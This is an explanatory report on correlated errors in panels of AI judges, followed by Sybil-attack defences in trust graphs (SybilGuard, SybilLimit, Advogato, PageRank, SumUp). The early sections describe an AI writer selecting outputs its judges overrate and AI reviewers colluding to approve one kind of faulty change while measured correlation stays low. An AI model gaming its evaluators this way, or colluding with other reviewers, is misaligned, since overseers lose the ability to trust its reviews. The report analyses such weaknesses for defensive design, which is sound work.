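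Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied a situation closer to the company's. They had 28 models accept or reject items in four tasks, one of which was to decide whether a program was correct. They estimated a latent correlation, which is the correlation between the underlying scores that judges are assumed to form before answering yes or no. It is usually higher than the correlation between the errors themselves, so it should not be used in the formula for effective votes. The latent correlation had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84 between repeated runs of one model, and was about 0.6 between models from different families. Taking a majority of three runs of the same model barely helped.

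Li and Hai also give the error rate that remains however large the panel becomes. If each judge is right with probability p, which must be above one half, and the latent correlation is ρ, the majority's error rate approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example company, one reviewer misses 20% of the 3,000 faulty changes, or 600 a day. With ρ = 0.6, an endless panel from different families would still miss about 420. With ρ = 0.84, an endless panel of copies would miss about 540, and with ρ = 1 it would miss all 600. The calculation assumes equally good judges with a single shared source of error, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that even a perfect supply of extra reviewers would leave most of the missed faults in place.

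### Whether deliberate variety helps

Replacing a copy with a different model clearly lowers the correlation, but it is less clear that the replacement has to come from another developer. In SynthAVE, the average correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. The gap was smaller in Kohli's MNLI panel, at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across, and the most correlated pair came from different developers (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60). Li and Hai found no clear effect of family after controlling for model capability.

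Choosing judges by their measured errors seems to work better than choosing them by brand. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges in their pool and replaced one or two of them with models that ranked between 15th and 32nd. With the best replacements, the panel's accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and a measure of its diversity rose by 25% to 56%. The gain came from removing strong models that duplicated each other. The researchers selected and tested the panels on the same items, so the improvement on new items would probably be smaller.

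It can also help to give the same model different material. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) had one model classify speakers at city council meetings in three ways, each with different examples or context. The three versions were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time separately, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. Between 24% and 30% of each version's errors were ones the other two didn't make. The gain over the best single version was only one point, but a company could get it without buying a second model, for example by giving one reviewer the payment provider's logs and another the design documents.

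When Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the options or made the judges' sampling more random, the effective number of votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. This doesn't necessarily contradict the result for copies that reason before answering, because reasoning may make one model's runs less alike while leading different models into the same mistake.

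Using different types of judges does not guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of automatic judge, and finds that the two make correlated errors.

Human programmers' mistakes are not fully independent either. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts the 1986 Knight–Leveson experiment, which tested this idea and found that the versions' failures were strongly correlated. A later study found that using several versions could still be worthwhile even if they were not fully independent.

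Standards for critical software still rely on separate organisations. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that the IEEE 1012 standard defines independence as technical, managerial and financial, so two firms that license the same model can count as independent.

### Judges with a reason to agree

All of these correlations come from items with known answers. A company that has only its reviewers' verdicts cannot estimate the error its reviewers share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this for judges that give scores. If every judge rates a certain kind of change two points too high, the scores are the same as accurate judges would give if those changes were two points better, so no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish the two cases.

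Even a correlation measured against known answers may not hold when someone selects the work to suit the panel. A writer that produces K versions of a change and submits the one with the highest average score will tend to pick one that the judges overrate, even if the judges do not cooperate with it. Afrin and Shihab show that, if large errors are rare enough and the judges have no constant bias, the expected overrating is at most √(2v ln K), where v is a bound on the spread of the panel's average error. This limit grows slowly with K, by a factor of 1.7 between 10 versions and 1,000. Adding judges shrinks v towards zero if their errors are independent, but any error they share remains for the writer to exploit.

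If the judges do cooperate, the formula can be badly misleading. For example, nine reviewers might each miss 20% of ordinary faults independently, but agree to approve one kind of faulty change. If that kind makes up 10 of the 1,000 faulty changes in a test, the measured correlation between the reviewers' errors is only about 0.04. The formula then gives a value of almost seven independent votes, even though the panel has only one on those 10 changes.

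## Attack edges and the number of false identities a trust graph admits

Researchers who study trust graphs assume that all dishonest identities work for one attacker, who can create as many more as it likes, and ask how many of them honest members will accept. Douceur found no limit without a central authority, but later researchers found one by relying on the trust of honest people, which an attacker can't gain without effort or expense.

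### Many accounts on a few links

Dan can open a thousand accounts at the tool library in an afternoon and have them all vouch for each other, but to connect them to the honest members he has to persuade someone like Ana or Ben to trust one of them. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) describes a protocol, first presented in 2006, that uses this difference. In its trust graph, a link means that two people know each other well, as colleagues or relatives do, and trust each other not to launch a Sybil attack. The honest members and the links among them form the honest region, the attacker's accounts form the Sybil region, and the links between the two regions are called attack edges.

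In a small example, 20 honest members each have five links to other honest members, for a total of 50 links. Dan has 20 accounts, linked to each other in the same pattern by another 50 links. Ana and Ben, who are honest, each trust both Dan and "Erin", which creates four attack edges between the two groups. Removing those four of the 104 links would split the graph into two disconnected groups.

Conductance measures how easily a set of points comes away from the rest of a graph. For a set S, it is

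φ(S) = (number of links that leave S) / (sum of the number of links at each point in S)

Links inside S count twice in the denominator, once for each end. For Dan's accounts, φ is 4/(100 + 4), or about 0.04. For ten honest members picked at random, it would be about 0.5, since roughly half of their links lead outside the ten. The conductance of a whole graph is the lowest φ of any set that contains no more than half of all link ends, so here it is at most 0.04.

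Low conductance goes with a long mixing time. A random walk follows a randomly chosen link at each step, and the mixing time is the number of steps it needs before its position is nearly independent of where it started. Among the 20 honest members alone, a few steps would make every member a likely stopping place. But a walk on the left of the page has only about a 4% chance of crossing to the right at each step, so it takes a long time to become equally likely to be on either side. Researchers call a graph fast mixing if its mixing time grows only with the logarithm of the number of members. A fast-mixing network of a million people might need 10 or 20 steps.

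The drawing is symmetrical, so it doesn't show which half is the real library. *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses* (Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues, 2012) lists three assumptions shared by schemes that detect Sybils this way. The honest region is fast mixing, the attacker can create only a limited number of links into it, and the system knows at least one honest identity to start from. In SybilGuard, each honest member starts from itself.

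### Routes that merge

Searching directly for the smallest cut in a large graph is computationally hard and requires a map of the whole network. SybilGuard does not need a map. Each member randomly creates a fixed table that pairs every incoming link with one outgoing link. If Ana has links to Ben, Carla and Dan, her table might send whatever arrives from Ben to Carla, from Carla to Dan, and from Dan to Ben. A route through these tables resembles a random walk, except that routes arriving at a member by the same link always leave by the same link.

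Because the pairing is one-to-one, two routes that travel along the same link in the same direction stay together from then on, and any route can be traced backwards. So only one route crosses a given link in a given direction as its first step, only one as its second, and so on.

Each member sends a route of w steps along each of its links and registers its public key with the members on that route. To decide whether to accept a stranger, Carla checks whether the stranger's routes meet hers and asks the member at the meeting point whether the stranger's key is registered there. She accepts the stranger if enough of her routes pass this check.

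Two honest routes will probably meet, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small crowd often share a birthday. Suppose a network has a million members and each route passes through 1,000 of them, picked independently at random. Taking one member from each route gives a million possible pairs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being the same person, so the chance of at least one meeting is about 63%. Somewhat longer routes raise this close to 100%. In a network with n honest members, each route therefore needs on the order of √n random members. A walk takes about log n steps to reach each new one, so the routes must be on the order of √n log n steps long.

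Dan's routes must cross an attack edge to meet one of Carla's routes in the honest region. Routes that cross the same attack edge merge and reach the meeting point through the same link. They differ only in how many steps they have taken, and the member at the meeting point keeps one registration for each number of steps. One attack edge therefore provides at most w places, however many accounts Dan has. With g attack edges, Carla accepts at most gw Sybils.

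### The chance that a walk escapes

This argument requires Carla's own routes to stay in the honest region. If one of them crosses an attack edge, Dan can send it wherever he likes and register any accounts he wants along it. Yu and colleagues proved that a random walk of l steps, starting from a randomly chosen honest member, crosses one of the g attack edges with probability at most

gl/n

The walk starts at each of the n honest members with probability 1/n and is equally likely to follow any of that member's links, so it crosses a given link in a given direction with probability at most 1/n. It then reaches a member with d links with probability at most d/n, and dividing by d gives the same limit for each link at the next step and every later one. Adding this limit over g attack edges and l steps gives a probability of at most gl/n that the walk crosses an attack edge.

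With a million honest members and a walk of 10 steps, 1,000 attack edges give at most a 1% chance that the walk crosses one. With 100,000 attack edges the bound reaches 100%, which makes it uninformative, but the real chance may still be small. If members have about 22 links each and the attack edges are scattered at random, a rough calculation puts it near 5%. The bound is also an average over starting points, and a member next to an attack edge runs a much higher risk than one farther away.

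SybilGuard's weakness is its long routes. In a test on an artificial network of a million members, it needed routes of 1,906 steps. At that length, the bound is already 19% with 100 attack edges, and with 1,000 it exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

### SybilLimit

*SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) replaced the long routes with many short ones. Each member sends out on the order of √m routes, where m is the number of links in the honest region, and each route is about as long as the mixing time. A member registers its key only at the last link of each route, called the tail, and a verifier accepts a stranger if one of the stranger's tails matches one of the verifier's.

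The improvement comes from counting tails. In each of the r rounds, an attack edge gives the attacker at most w tails in the honest region, so g attack edges give at most rgw tails. Each of the verifier's r tails is close to a random pick from the 2m directed links, so the expected number of matches is at most r × rgw/2m. Since r² is a fixed multiple of m, this bound is a fixed multiple of gw, and w is now only of the order of log n.

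With so many routes, some of the verifier's own routes will escape, and the attacker could use their tails to get any number of accounts accepted. To prevent this, the verifier counts how many acceptances depend on each tail and refuses a newcomer who would push a tail's count far above the average.

The guarantee requires the honest region to be fast mixing and g to stay below the order of n/log n. Under these conditions, with high probability, nearly every honest member accepts nearly all the other honest members and at most O(log n) Sybils per attack edge, meaning the number grows at most in proportion to log n.

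| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Route length in the million-member test | 1,906 steps | 10 steps |
| Sybils accepted per attack edge, as proved | O(√n log n) | O(log n) |
| Sybils accepted per attack edge, in the test | about 2,000 | about 10 |
| Attack edges at which the guarantee fails | about 15,000 | about 100,000 |
| Attack edges needed for Sybils to outnumber honest members | about 500 | nearly 100,000 |

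This approach cannot do much better. Yu and colleagues proved that any protocol that relies only on mixing time must accept at least a constant number of Sybils per attack edge. An attacker can pick g honest members and attach a small group of c false accounts to each, using one attack edge per group. The enlarged graph mixes about as fast as an ordinary network of n + cg members, so its mixing does not reveal the false accounts. In the library, the method can stop Dan from attaching a thousand accounts to one friendship, but it will accept a thousand accounts if he uses each one to befriend a different member.

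### Are attack edges scarce?

SybilGuard's design gave reasons to expect few attack edges. Two friends exchange a secret key outside the network, for example by telephone, and honest members keep their links below a limit such as 30. If Dan passes the key he shares with Ana to his other accounts, Ana's software still treats all their messages as coming over one link. Even an attacker who takes over an honest member's computer gains only that member's existing links.

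But many later proposals were meant for online social networks, where a link may mean only that somebody clicked "accept". In *SoK*, a survey of these defences, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues (2013) tested how many such clicks an attacker would need. They used a graph of Facebook users in New Orleans, with 63,392 people and 816,886 friendships, and gave the attacker a copy of it as the Sybil region. The attacker tried to create as many attack edges as there were honest friendships, and honest users accepted each request with probability p.

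When p was 1%, the attacker got 8,119 attack edges, about one for every eight honest users, and the estimated conductance of the graph fell from 0.020 to 0.005, a drop that a defender could notice. When p was 10%, the attacker got 81,434 attack edges, about 1.3 for every honest user, and the estimated conductance was 0.020, the same as before the attack. With that many random links between the halves, the cut between honest users and Sybils no longer stood out from the cuts among honest users.

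As one would expect from these figures, SybilLimit separated honest users from Sybils very well when p was 1%, and got worse quickly as p rose. Other features of the graph would have helped a defender even less. An attacker who copies the honest region reproduces its distribution of popular and unpopular users without any attack edges, and adding one attack edge can at most double the longest distance between two users. Alvisi and colleagues concluded that, of the four properties they examined, conductance was the hardest to fake, but that an attacker with enough links could fake it too.

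Evidence from real networks is mixed. On Tuenti, a social network, a team found large clusters of fake accounts with a limited number of links to honest users, as the theory assumes. An undisclosed share of the other accounts were also fake. On Renren, a Chinese social network, researchers found fake accounts that each had many links to honest users and did not form clusters. This resembles the case in which Dan makes a thousand friends under a thousand names, except that each name has many friends.

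Alvisi and colleagues simulated the Renren pattern on their Facebook graph and measured how often each defence ranked a random honest user above a random Sybil. Random guessing would score 50%. SybilLimit scored 45%, SybilGuard 44%, and three other methods between 34% and 49%. All five did worse than chance because a fake account with many honest friends looks better connected than an ordinary user with few.

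Simple checks worked better on Renren. According to Alvisi and colleagues, researchers who studied the network could identify more than 98% of the Sybils, with fewer than 0.5% false alarms, by flagging accounts that had more than half of their friend requests refused and whose friends were hardly ever friends with each other. An attacker can get around both checks by having its accounts befriend each other. But if honest users accept one request in ten, an account that gains one honest friend also collects nine refusals, so it needs eight accepted requests from other Sybils to bring its acceptance rate up to 50%. That pushes the attacker back towards a dense cluster with relatively few attack edges, which SybilLimit can detect. Alvisi and colleagues therefore recommend using several kinds of defence together.

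A community can also try to keep links scarce by rule. The currency Ğ1 pays every member a kind of basic income, so it has to prevent people from joining twice. Five members who know a newcomer well must vouch for them, nobody may vouch for more than 100 people, and at least 80% of the well-connected members must be within five steps of the newcomer. Isenmann (2025), in *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies*, calculated how many false members five attackers could create under simplified versions of these rules. In the worst case, where every well-connected member has vouched for all five, the attackers could create about 20 billion.

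On the real graph, which had 2,590 members in April 2020, five attackers using a simple strategy could usually add about 100 false members, and in a few cases about 1,500. This is far better than the situation in Lemma 3 of Douceur's paper, where five dishonest vouchers could admit any number. A cleverer attacker might add more, since Isenmann describes the simulated strategy as inefficient, but the calculation also leaves out the currency's waiting periods, which would slow any attack. A hundred false members may also be hard to avoid, because the rules treat five attackers bringing in false accounts the same way as five honest people bringing in their friends.

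### Is the honest region well mixed?

Even if attack edges are scarce, the method works only if honest people are closely connected to each other. To check whether real networks meet this condition, Yu and colleagues ran SybilLimit on data from two social networks, Friendster and LiveJournal, each with more than 900,000 members, and on a graph of about 106,000 computer scientists linked by joint papers. Routes of 10 steps were enough on the social networks. The graph of scientists needed 15, and SybilLimit accepted about 20 Sybils per attack edge there, compared with 10 on the social networks. They took these results as the first evidence that real social networks are fast mixing.

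However, they had first removed everyone with fewer than five links. Later studies found that social networks mix much more slowly than the theory requires, and that removing poorly connected members hides this but excludes many people. When Alvisi and colleagues applied the same step to their own graphs, it removed 36% of the Facebook users and more than 85% of the members of a network of Wikipedia editors. SybilLimit in effect treats all these people as Sybils. In the tool library, this step would exclude any newcomer who had only the two vouchers the rules require.

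Honest communities can also have few links between them. Suppose the library opens a second branch across the river, and only three people belong to both. The cut between the branches is then as thin as the cut between the first branch and Dan's accounts. Viswanath and colleagues point out that a member of one community can't tell from the graph alone whether a distant cluster is honest. Ana can either accept only her own branch and reject the honest people across the river, or accept them and let Dan's accounts in too.

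The guarantees still have some value. *Exploiting Temporal Dynamics in Sybil Defenses* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2015) notes that the number of Sybils SybilLimit accepts grows in proportion to the mixing time, so a network that mixes three times as slowly lets in about three times as many per attack edge. That may be tolerable if attack edges are rare. But slower mixing also requires longer random routes, which are more likely to cross into the Sybil region, so the network can withstand fewer attack edges before the guarantee fails.

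### Ranking the neighbourhood of a trusted seed

One response is to stop trying to classify every identity. Alvisi and colleagues propose that each honest member instead list the identities it has most reason to trust, starting with its own community. Viswanath and colleagues had already argued that existing schemes implicitly did something similar. Each scheme in effect ranked all identities by how closely they were connected to a trusted one, then applied a cutoff.

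Alvisi and colleagues recommend a method based on a random walk. At each step, the walk returns to the seed with a small probability α and otherwise follows a random link. An identity's trust score is the share of time the walk spends at that identity, divided by the identity's number of links. Without this division, an attacker could raise a Sybil's score simply by linking it to many other Sybils.

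They proved that this works under conditions on only the seed's own community. Let S be an honest community of |S| members with mixing time τ, and let the number of links leaving it be small compared with |S|/τ. If α is 1/(10τ), then for almost every seed in S, the first |S| places in the ranking go almost entirely to members of S. The proof also assumes that the number of links per member follows a power law, with a few very popular members and many unpopular ones. For a community of 5,000 people with a mixing time of 20, the number of links to the outside must be well below 250. Those links may lead to honest strangers or to Sybils, so it no longer matters that Ana can't tell the two apart.

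On the Facebook graph, this method did about as well when honest users accepted 5% of the attacker's requests as SybilLimit did at 1%, and it worked without removing the poorly connected users. But it was one of the five methods that did worse than chance against the Renren pattern, with 37%. It also doesn't help a member who needs to deal with strangers from far away, as is usual on an online marketplace.

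How well such a method resists Sybils depends heavily on its details. An earlier method grew a community outwards from the seed, each time adding the neighbour that left the conductance lowest. Alvisi and colleagues built an attack in which a chain of Sybils, each linked to the two before it and the two after it, is connected to one honest member by two attack edges. Adding each Sybil keeps the conductance low, so the method accepts the whole chain.

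### Attacks that take time

All these guarantees limit the number of Sybils that exist at one moment, but an attacker can replace its accounts over time. SybilLimit lets members replace their keys, which honest people need to do if their keys are stolen. An attacker can therefore delete a Sybil that has already voted or been banned and register a new one in its place. Liu and colleagues point out that the number of Sybils never exceeds the limit at any one time, but a vote that stays open for a week could count many more.

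Liu and colleagues also showed that turnover can break the limit itself. SybilLimit controls escaped routes by comparing the number of acceptances on each tail with the average. An attacker can raise that average by registering a stream of short-lived accounts at honest tails. This also raises the cap on the escaped tails, so the attacker can then use them to admit as many accounts as it wants at the same time. The attack needs about r times fewer attack edges than SybilLimit claims to tolerate, and r was between 3,000 and 12,000 in the original tests. They demonstrated it on a graph of 46,952 Facebook users, with ten malicious members and 80 attack edges in total.

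Attack edges can change as well. An attacker that can maintain only 100 friendships may drop the ones that led to detection and make new ones elsewhere. Liu and colleagues simulated this against SybilInfer, a method that estimates which accounts are Sybils, starting from a trusted user known to be honest. Over ten rounds, the attacker kept the links that had survived and placed new ones closer and closer to the trusted user. SybilInfer made more and more mistakes even though the number of attack edges stayed the same. An attacker can work out who the trusted user is by watching which of its accounts get caught.

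The most natural remedy for friendships that are too easy to form is to count only links between people who regularly interact. These links are harder to fake in large numbers, but they also form and disappear more often than friendships do, so an attacker has more changes to exploit.

### A defence that lets attack edges multiply

*Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure* (Schonebeck, Snook and Yu, 2016) drops the assumption that attack edges are scarce. It assumes instead that a random fraction ρ of honest members will accept anyone, while the rest refuse every Sybil. The attacker can create any number of links to the members who accept anyone, so the model covers attacks like the one on Renren. *More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests* (2025) uses a similar model, in which each user accepts either all Sybil requests or none.

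The defence relies on friends tending to be alike. If members were placed on a map by where they live, what they earn and what they believe, those close together would often know each other. Let p be the chance that two nearby members are friends. In a neighbourhood of 100 people, with p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.1, an honest member should know about 30 of the others. A Sybil posing as a local can link only to the ten or so gullible members. A Sybil with thousands of friends scattered over the whole map does no better, because it has too few in any one neighbourhood.

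The algorithm starts with a small neighbourhood, treats everyone in it as honest, and admits the people nearby who have enough links into it. It then moves to an overlapping neighbourhood and repeats this until it has covered the dense core of the network. A starting neighbourhood might already contain Sybils, so the algorithm tries many, and the proof shows that most of them contain none. If p is sufficiently larger than ρ and the core is dense enough, the final list contains the whole core and, with high probability, no Sybils.

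The proof requires a limit on the total number of Sybils, since an attacker with unlimited accounts could build a second copy of the network. A trusted seed removes the need for that limit, but then ρ must be smaller than about p³ instead of p. In the example, p³ is 0.027, so the defence would no longer work if one member in ten were gullible, unless members knew nearly half of their neighbours.

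The list also leaves out many honest people. Schonebeck and colleagues measured how much of four real networks had the required structure. In a Facebook dataset of 4,039 people, 34% were in the core if each had to be linked to at least 10% of those nearby, and about 19% if the minimum was 20%. On Epinions, a product review site, the core was about 2% of members even with a minimum of 5%. Such a list may be enough for collecting a fair sample of opinions, but it doesn't help in deciding whether to accept a message from someone who isn't on it.

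The choice of threshold also determines how many gullible members the defence can tolerate. The 34% figure is useful only if fewer than one member in ten can be fooled and the gullible members are spread at random. If gullible people tend to be friends with each other, a Sybil could find a neighbourhood where it knows as many people as an honest member would. Copies of one AI model would probably violate the assumption completely (an inference, since the paper is about people), because a request that fools one copy is likely to fool most of the others.

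## How much trust one mistaken voucher can pass on

Random-route defences limit the number of Sybils per attack edge, which doesn't help much when there are many attack edges. An older family of methods instead limits how much trust each honest member can pass on, no matter how many bad accounts that member vouches for. These methods must also start from a trusted seed. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that a rule that treats all identities alike cannot withstand Sybils.

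### Why trust needs a starting point

When Dan linked his 20 accounts in the same pattern as the honest members, nothing in the graph showed which half was the real library. The theorem makes this precise for reputation functions, which give every identity in a trust graph a score. A reputation function is symmetric if renaming the identities doesn't change their scores. It is rank-sybilproof if nobody can use extra accounts to catch up with an identity that used to score higher. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric function is rank-sybilproof unless it gives everyone the same score.

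To see why, take any graph in which Ana scores higher than Dan. Dan opens a new account to match every identity in the graph, including his own, and copies all the links between them. The graph now contains the original and a separate, identical copy. Swapping every identity with its copy leaves the graph unchanged, so any symmetric function must give Ana and her copy the same score. Dan, who started behind Ana, now controls an account that scores the same as hers.

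This attack needs as many false accounts as there are members, but the lecture slides *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) give a stronger version of the theorem in which the attacker may add only one account. The slides list PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, among the functions that fail.

The library can solve this by setting its software to start from Ana's real account. Dan can still copy her links, but that doesn't change where the software starts.

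A seed alone is not enough, however. *A comparison of two trust metrics* (Ruderman, 2004) describes two extreme rules. One accepts only the seed, which is perfectly safe but useless, because someone must choose every trusted identity by hand. The other accepts everyone within k steps of the seed, where k is at least 2. It fails as soon as an honest member at most k − 2 steps away vouches for one bad account, because that account can vouch for any number of others, all within k steps of the seed.

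### Trust as a limited flow

*Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification* (Levien and Aiken, 1998) examines how to decide whether a public key belongs to the person named on it. Suppose d people certify each key. An attacker who takes over all d certifiers of a widely accepted key can make them certify a forgery instead. The copying argument then applies on a smaller scale. The graph looks just as it did before, with the forgery in place of the real key, so no rule can tell the difference.

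They designed a rule based on network flow that comes close to this limit, so an attack on d − 1 certifiers will usually fail. A variant does better against an attacker who deceives people without stealing their keys. This variant is based on the assumption that a deceived person may come to trust a false certifier but will not sign the forgery directly. The attacker must then fool the people who vouch for the certifiers, and there may be as many as d² of them. With d = 5, the attacker must steal five keys or deceive up to 25 people.

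But this rule judges each key separately, so an attacker who gets one forgery accepted can get a thousand accepted in the same way. Reputation scores that measure the largest flow from the seed to each account have the same weakness. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) explain in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that every Sybil can score as high as the attacker's own account, though no higher, so the Sybils' combined score has no limit.

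Stannat and colleagues call such scores at least rank-sybilproof. Loiseau disagrees, and a small example favours Loiseau. If most of Carla's trust reaches her through Dan, he can keep the trust he receives on one account and vouch for her from another that nobody trusts. Her score then falls, perhaps below his.

To limit the number of bad accounts, a rule must judge everyone at once and make them share a fixed supply of trust. Levien (2004), in the draft thesis *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*, calls this a group trust metric. Advogato, a website for free software developers that Levien launched in November 1999, used one to decide who could post articles. It works as follows:

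1. Give each identity x a capacity cₓ that depends on its distance from the seed. According to Ruderman, Advogato gave the seed 800 units, identities one or two steps away 200, those three steps away 50, and so on.
2. Split x into an entrance and an exit. A pipe that holds one unit runs from the entrance to a common drain, and a pipe that holds cₓ − 1 units runs from the entrance to the exit.
3. For each vouch, add a pipe of unlimited size from the voucher's exit to the entrance of the identity it vouched for.
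4. Send as many units as possible from the seed to the drain, and accept every identity whose own pipe to the drain carries a unit.

An identity with capacity 9 can therefore receive nine units, use one to be accepted, and pass on the other eight. Because the algorithm always takes the shortest available path, only accepted identities pass on trust.

Now let C be the set of mistaken vouchers, the honest identities that have vouched for bad ones. The theorem is that

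number of bad identities accepted ≤ Σ (cₓ − 1), summed over every x in C.

The proof separates the honest identities, including the mistaken vouchers, from the bad identities and the drain. Every unit starts on the honest side and ends in the drain, so the net flow out of the honest side equals the total number of identities accepted. Units can leave that side only by going straight from an honest identity to the drain, exactly one for each honest identity accepted, or by going from a mistaken voucher to a bad identity. Subtracting the accepted honest identities from the total shows that the number of bad identities accepted is at most the flow from mistaken vouchers to bad identities. Each mistaken voucher's share of that flow must first pass through its internal pipe, which can carry at most cₓ − 1 units.

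If Ana has capacity 10 and is the only mistaken voucher, at most nine of Dan's accounts get in, no matter how many he opens or how many she vouches for. This limit counts Ana once, whereas SybilLimit would count each of her vouches for Dan's accounts as a separate attack edge.

The nine units come from the same supply that honest newcomers need. If Ana vouches for Dan, somebody she vouched for last month may drop off the list. Levien regards this as unavoidable. In a group metric, a new vouch never reduces the number of identities accepted, but it can change which ones are accepted.

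The method seemed to work on Advogato. Levien reported more than 1,000 active members and very little spam or trolling, but he called this evidence anecdotal. A small site for programmers may not have attracted a determined attacker.

### A voucher that moves closer to the seed

The theorem implies that fooling some people can do much more damage than fooling others. With Advogato's capacities, a mistaken voucher three steps from the seed can admit up to 49 bad accounts, while a mistaken voucher one step away can admit up to 199. Ruderman objects that there is little reason to think people nearer the seed are proportionally harder to trick.

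Suppose fooling someone with capacity c takes the attacker c units of effort. Ruderman found a counterexample to the apparent rule that an attacker who uses 800 units can gain fewer than 800 accounts. In it, capacities fall from 400 to 100, 25, 8, 2 and 1 at successive distances. The attacker uses 800 units to fool one member, y, with capacity 400, and 400 distant members with capacity 1 each. As things stand, the distant members can't pass on any trust, so the limit is 399 bad accounts.

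But y has vouched for a bad account, and that account now vouches for all 400 distant members. They are suddenly two steps from y, and their capacity rises from 1 to 25. The limit becomes

400 × 24 + 399 = 9,999.

The theorem still holds because it uses the capacities after the attacker has raised them. The figure of 9,999 is only an upper bound. Every unit starts at the seed, so no attack can get more identities accepted than the seed's capacity, which was 800 on Advogato. Since y can still pass on only 399 units, the remaining trust would have to reach the 400 vouchers through honest members. Still, the example reveals a flaw in the design, because a bad account should not be able to increase anyone's capacity by vouching.

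### Walks that restart at the seed

PageRank avoids this flaw if it starts from trusted pages. It then uses random walks that keep returning to the seed, as does the ranking method that Alvisi and colleagues recommend. At each page, a walk stops with probability p, and a page's score is the share of walks that end there.

Ruderman proved that if no walk starts at a bad page, then

total score of bad pages after the attack ≤ (1/p − 1) × total score of mistaken vouchers before it.

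To prove the bound, let h be the probability that a walk ever visits a mistaken voucher. To reach a bad page, a walk must first visit a mistaken voucher and then continue, which happens with probability at most (1 − p)h. The attack does not change h, because the attacker can alter links only at mistaken vouchers and beyond them. Before the attack, a walk that reached a mistaken voucher stopped there with probability at least p, so the mistaken vouchers' total score was at least ph. Dividing (1 − p)h by ph gives the bound, 1/p − 1.

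This is also the average number of links in a walk. With p = 0.15, the value in the original PageRank paper, it is 5.67. If 2% of walks ended at mistaken vouchers before the attack, at most 11.3% can end at bad pages afterwards. With p = 0.5, the limit is 2%, but the average walk is only one step long and barely gets beyond the seed's immediate neighbours. Levien thought 0.15 was probably a good balance. Tran, Min and colleagues are less satisfied in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, because at such values an attacker can still multiply its own page's score by up to 1/p, or nearly seven.

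The limit depends on scores before the attack, so the attacker can't raise it by moving vouchers closer to the seed. Ruderman finds it ironic that PageRank, which Google's founders designed to measure attention, resists attacks better than Advogato's metric, which Levien designed to resist them.

However, the theorem limits the total score, not the number of accounts that share it. An attacker can concentrate the 11.3% on one page or spread it over a million. If a platform gives a vote to every account with a score of at least 0.1%, the attacker can get up to 113 votes.

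The starting pages also matter. If every page is equally likely to be the start, the function is symmetric again, and an attacker can gain score just by creating pages. Starting from the main page of each registered domain is better, because a domain costs about $10 a year, but an attacker can still buy a share of the starting pages.

### One vote per attack edge

Neither method is well suited to counting votes. According to Tran and colleagues, Advogato's metric gives most users no reputation, so most could not vote. Their system, SumUp, uses flow to collect votes on an item, such as a news article.

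A trusted vote collector takes the place of the seed, and each vote uses one unit of capacity on every link between the collector and the voter. If every link holds one unit, the attacker can cast at most one vote per attack edge, no matter how many Sybils it controls. But the collector can then receive only as many votes as it has links. If Ana collects the votes and has five links, she can count at most five votes from the whole library.

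SumUp gives extra capacity only to links near the vote collector. The collector hands out about as many tickets as it expects votes, and the tickets spread outwards through the network until they run out. A link's capacity is the number of tickets that passed along it plus one. The tickets reach an area that Tran and colleagues call the vote envelope, which has room for many votes. Every link outside it has a capacity of one.

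This works because few people vote on any one item. On Digg, a news site, 99% of popular articles received votes from fewer than 4,000 people, or about 1% of active users. The envelope can therefore stay small, and most attack edges will be outside it. Suppose the number of honest voters is proportional to the membership raised to some power below one, so that it grows more slowly than the membership. The expected number of bogus votes per attack edge then approaches one, compared with ten or more for SybilLimit.

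An attack edge inside the envelope can carry many more votes, so SumUp reduces the capacity of links that repeatedly carry votes the collector has marked as bogus. It penalises links rather than accounts because an attacker can replace an account in seconds but needs another honest person's trust to gain a new link.

In tests on the YouTube and Flickr networks, SumUp collected more than 90% of honest votes and limited bogus votes to about the number of attack edges. When Tran and colleagues applied it to Digg's voting records, it flagged hundreds of popular articles as suspicious. They checked a sample by hand and believed that at least half of the suspicious articles showed strong evidence of Sybil attacks.

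A dishonest member with thirty trusting friends has thirty attack edges, so even a limit of one vote per attack edge may let that member cast thirty votes by opening more accounts.

### 288 vouchers for one name

All these limits depend on the number of mistaken vouchers being small, which was not always the case on Advogato. Somebody created a fake account there called "rms", the initials by which programmers know Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement. Ruderman found that by December 2004, 288 users had certified the account at Master, the highest of the site's three levels, and only three accounts had more certifications at that level. The trust metric therefore rated it a Master.

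Most of these users presumably recognised the name and did not check who owned the account. At least one was "reasonably sure" that the account was not Stallman's, but certified it anyway because Stallman deserved the honour. The site treated this compliment as evidence of identity.

Advogato's capacities limited the possible damage. No account outside the seed could hold more than 200 units, so the owner of "rms" could have got at most 199 accomplices accepted through it. That protection depended on all 288 vouches going to one account. If the same people had also vouched for other false celebrities, the limit would have been the sum of what each mistaken voucher could pass on. With a capacity of 50 each, that is 288 × 49, or 14,112, which is far more than the seed could supply, so the theorem would still have been true but would no longer have protected the site.

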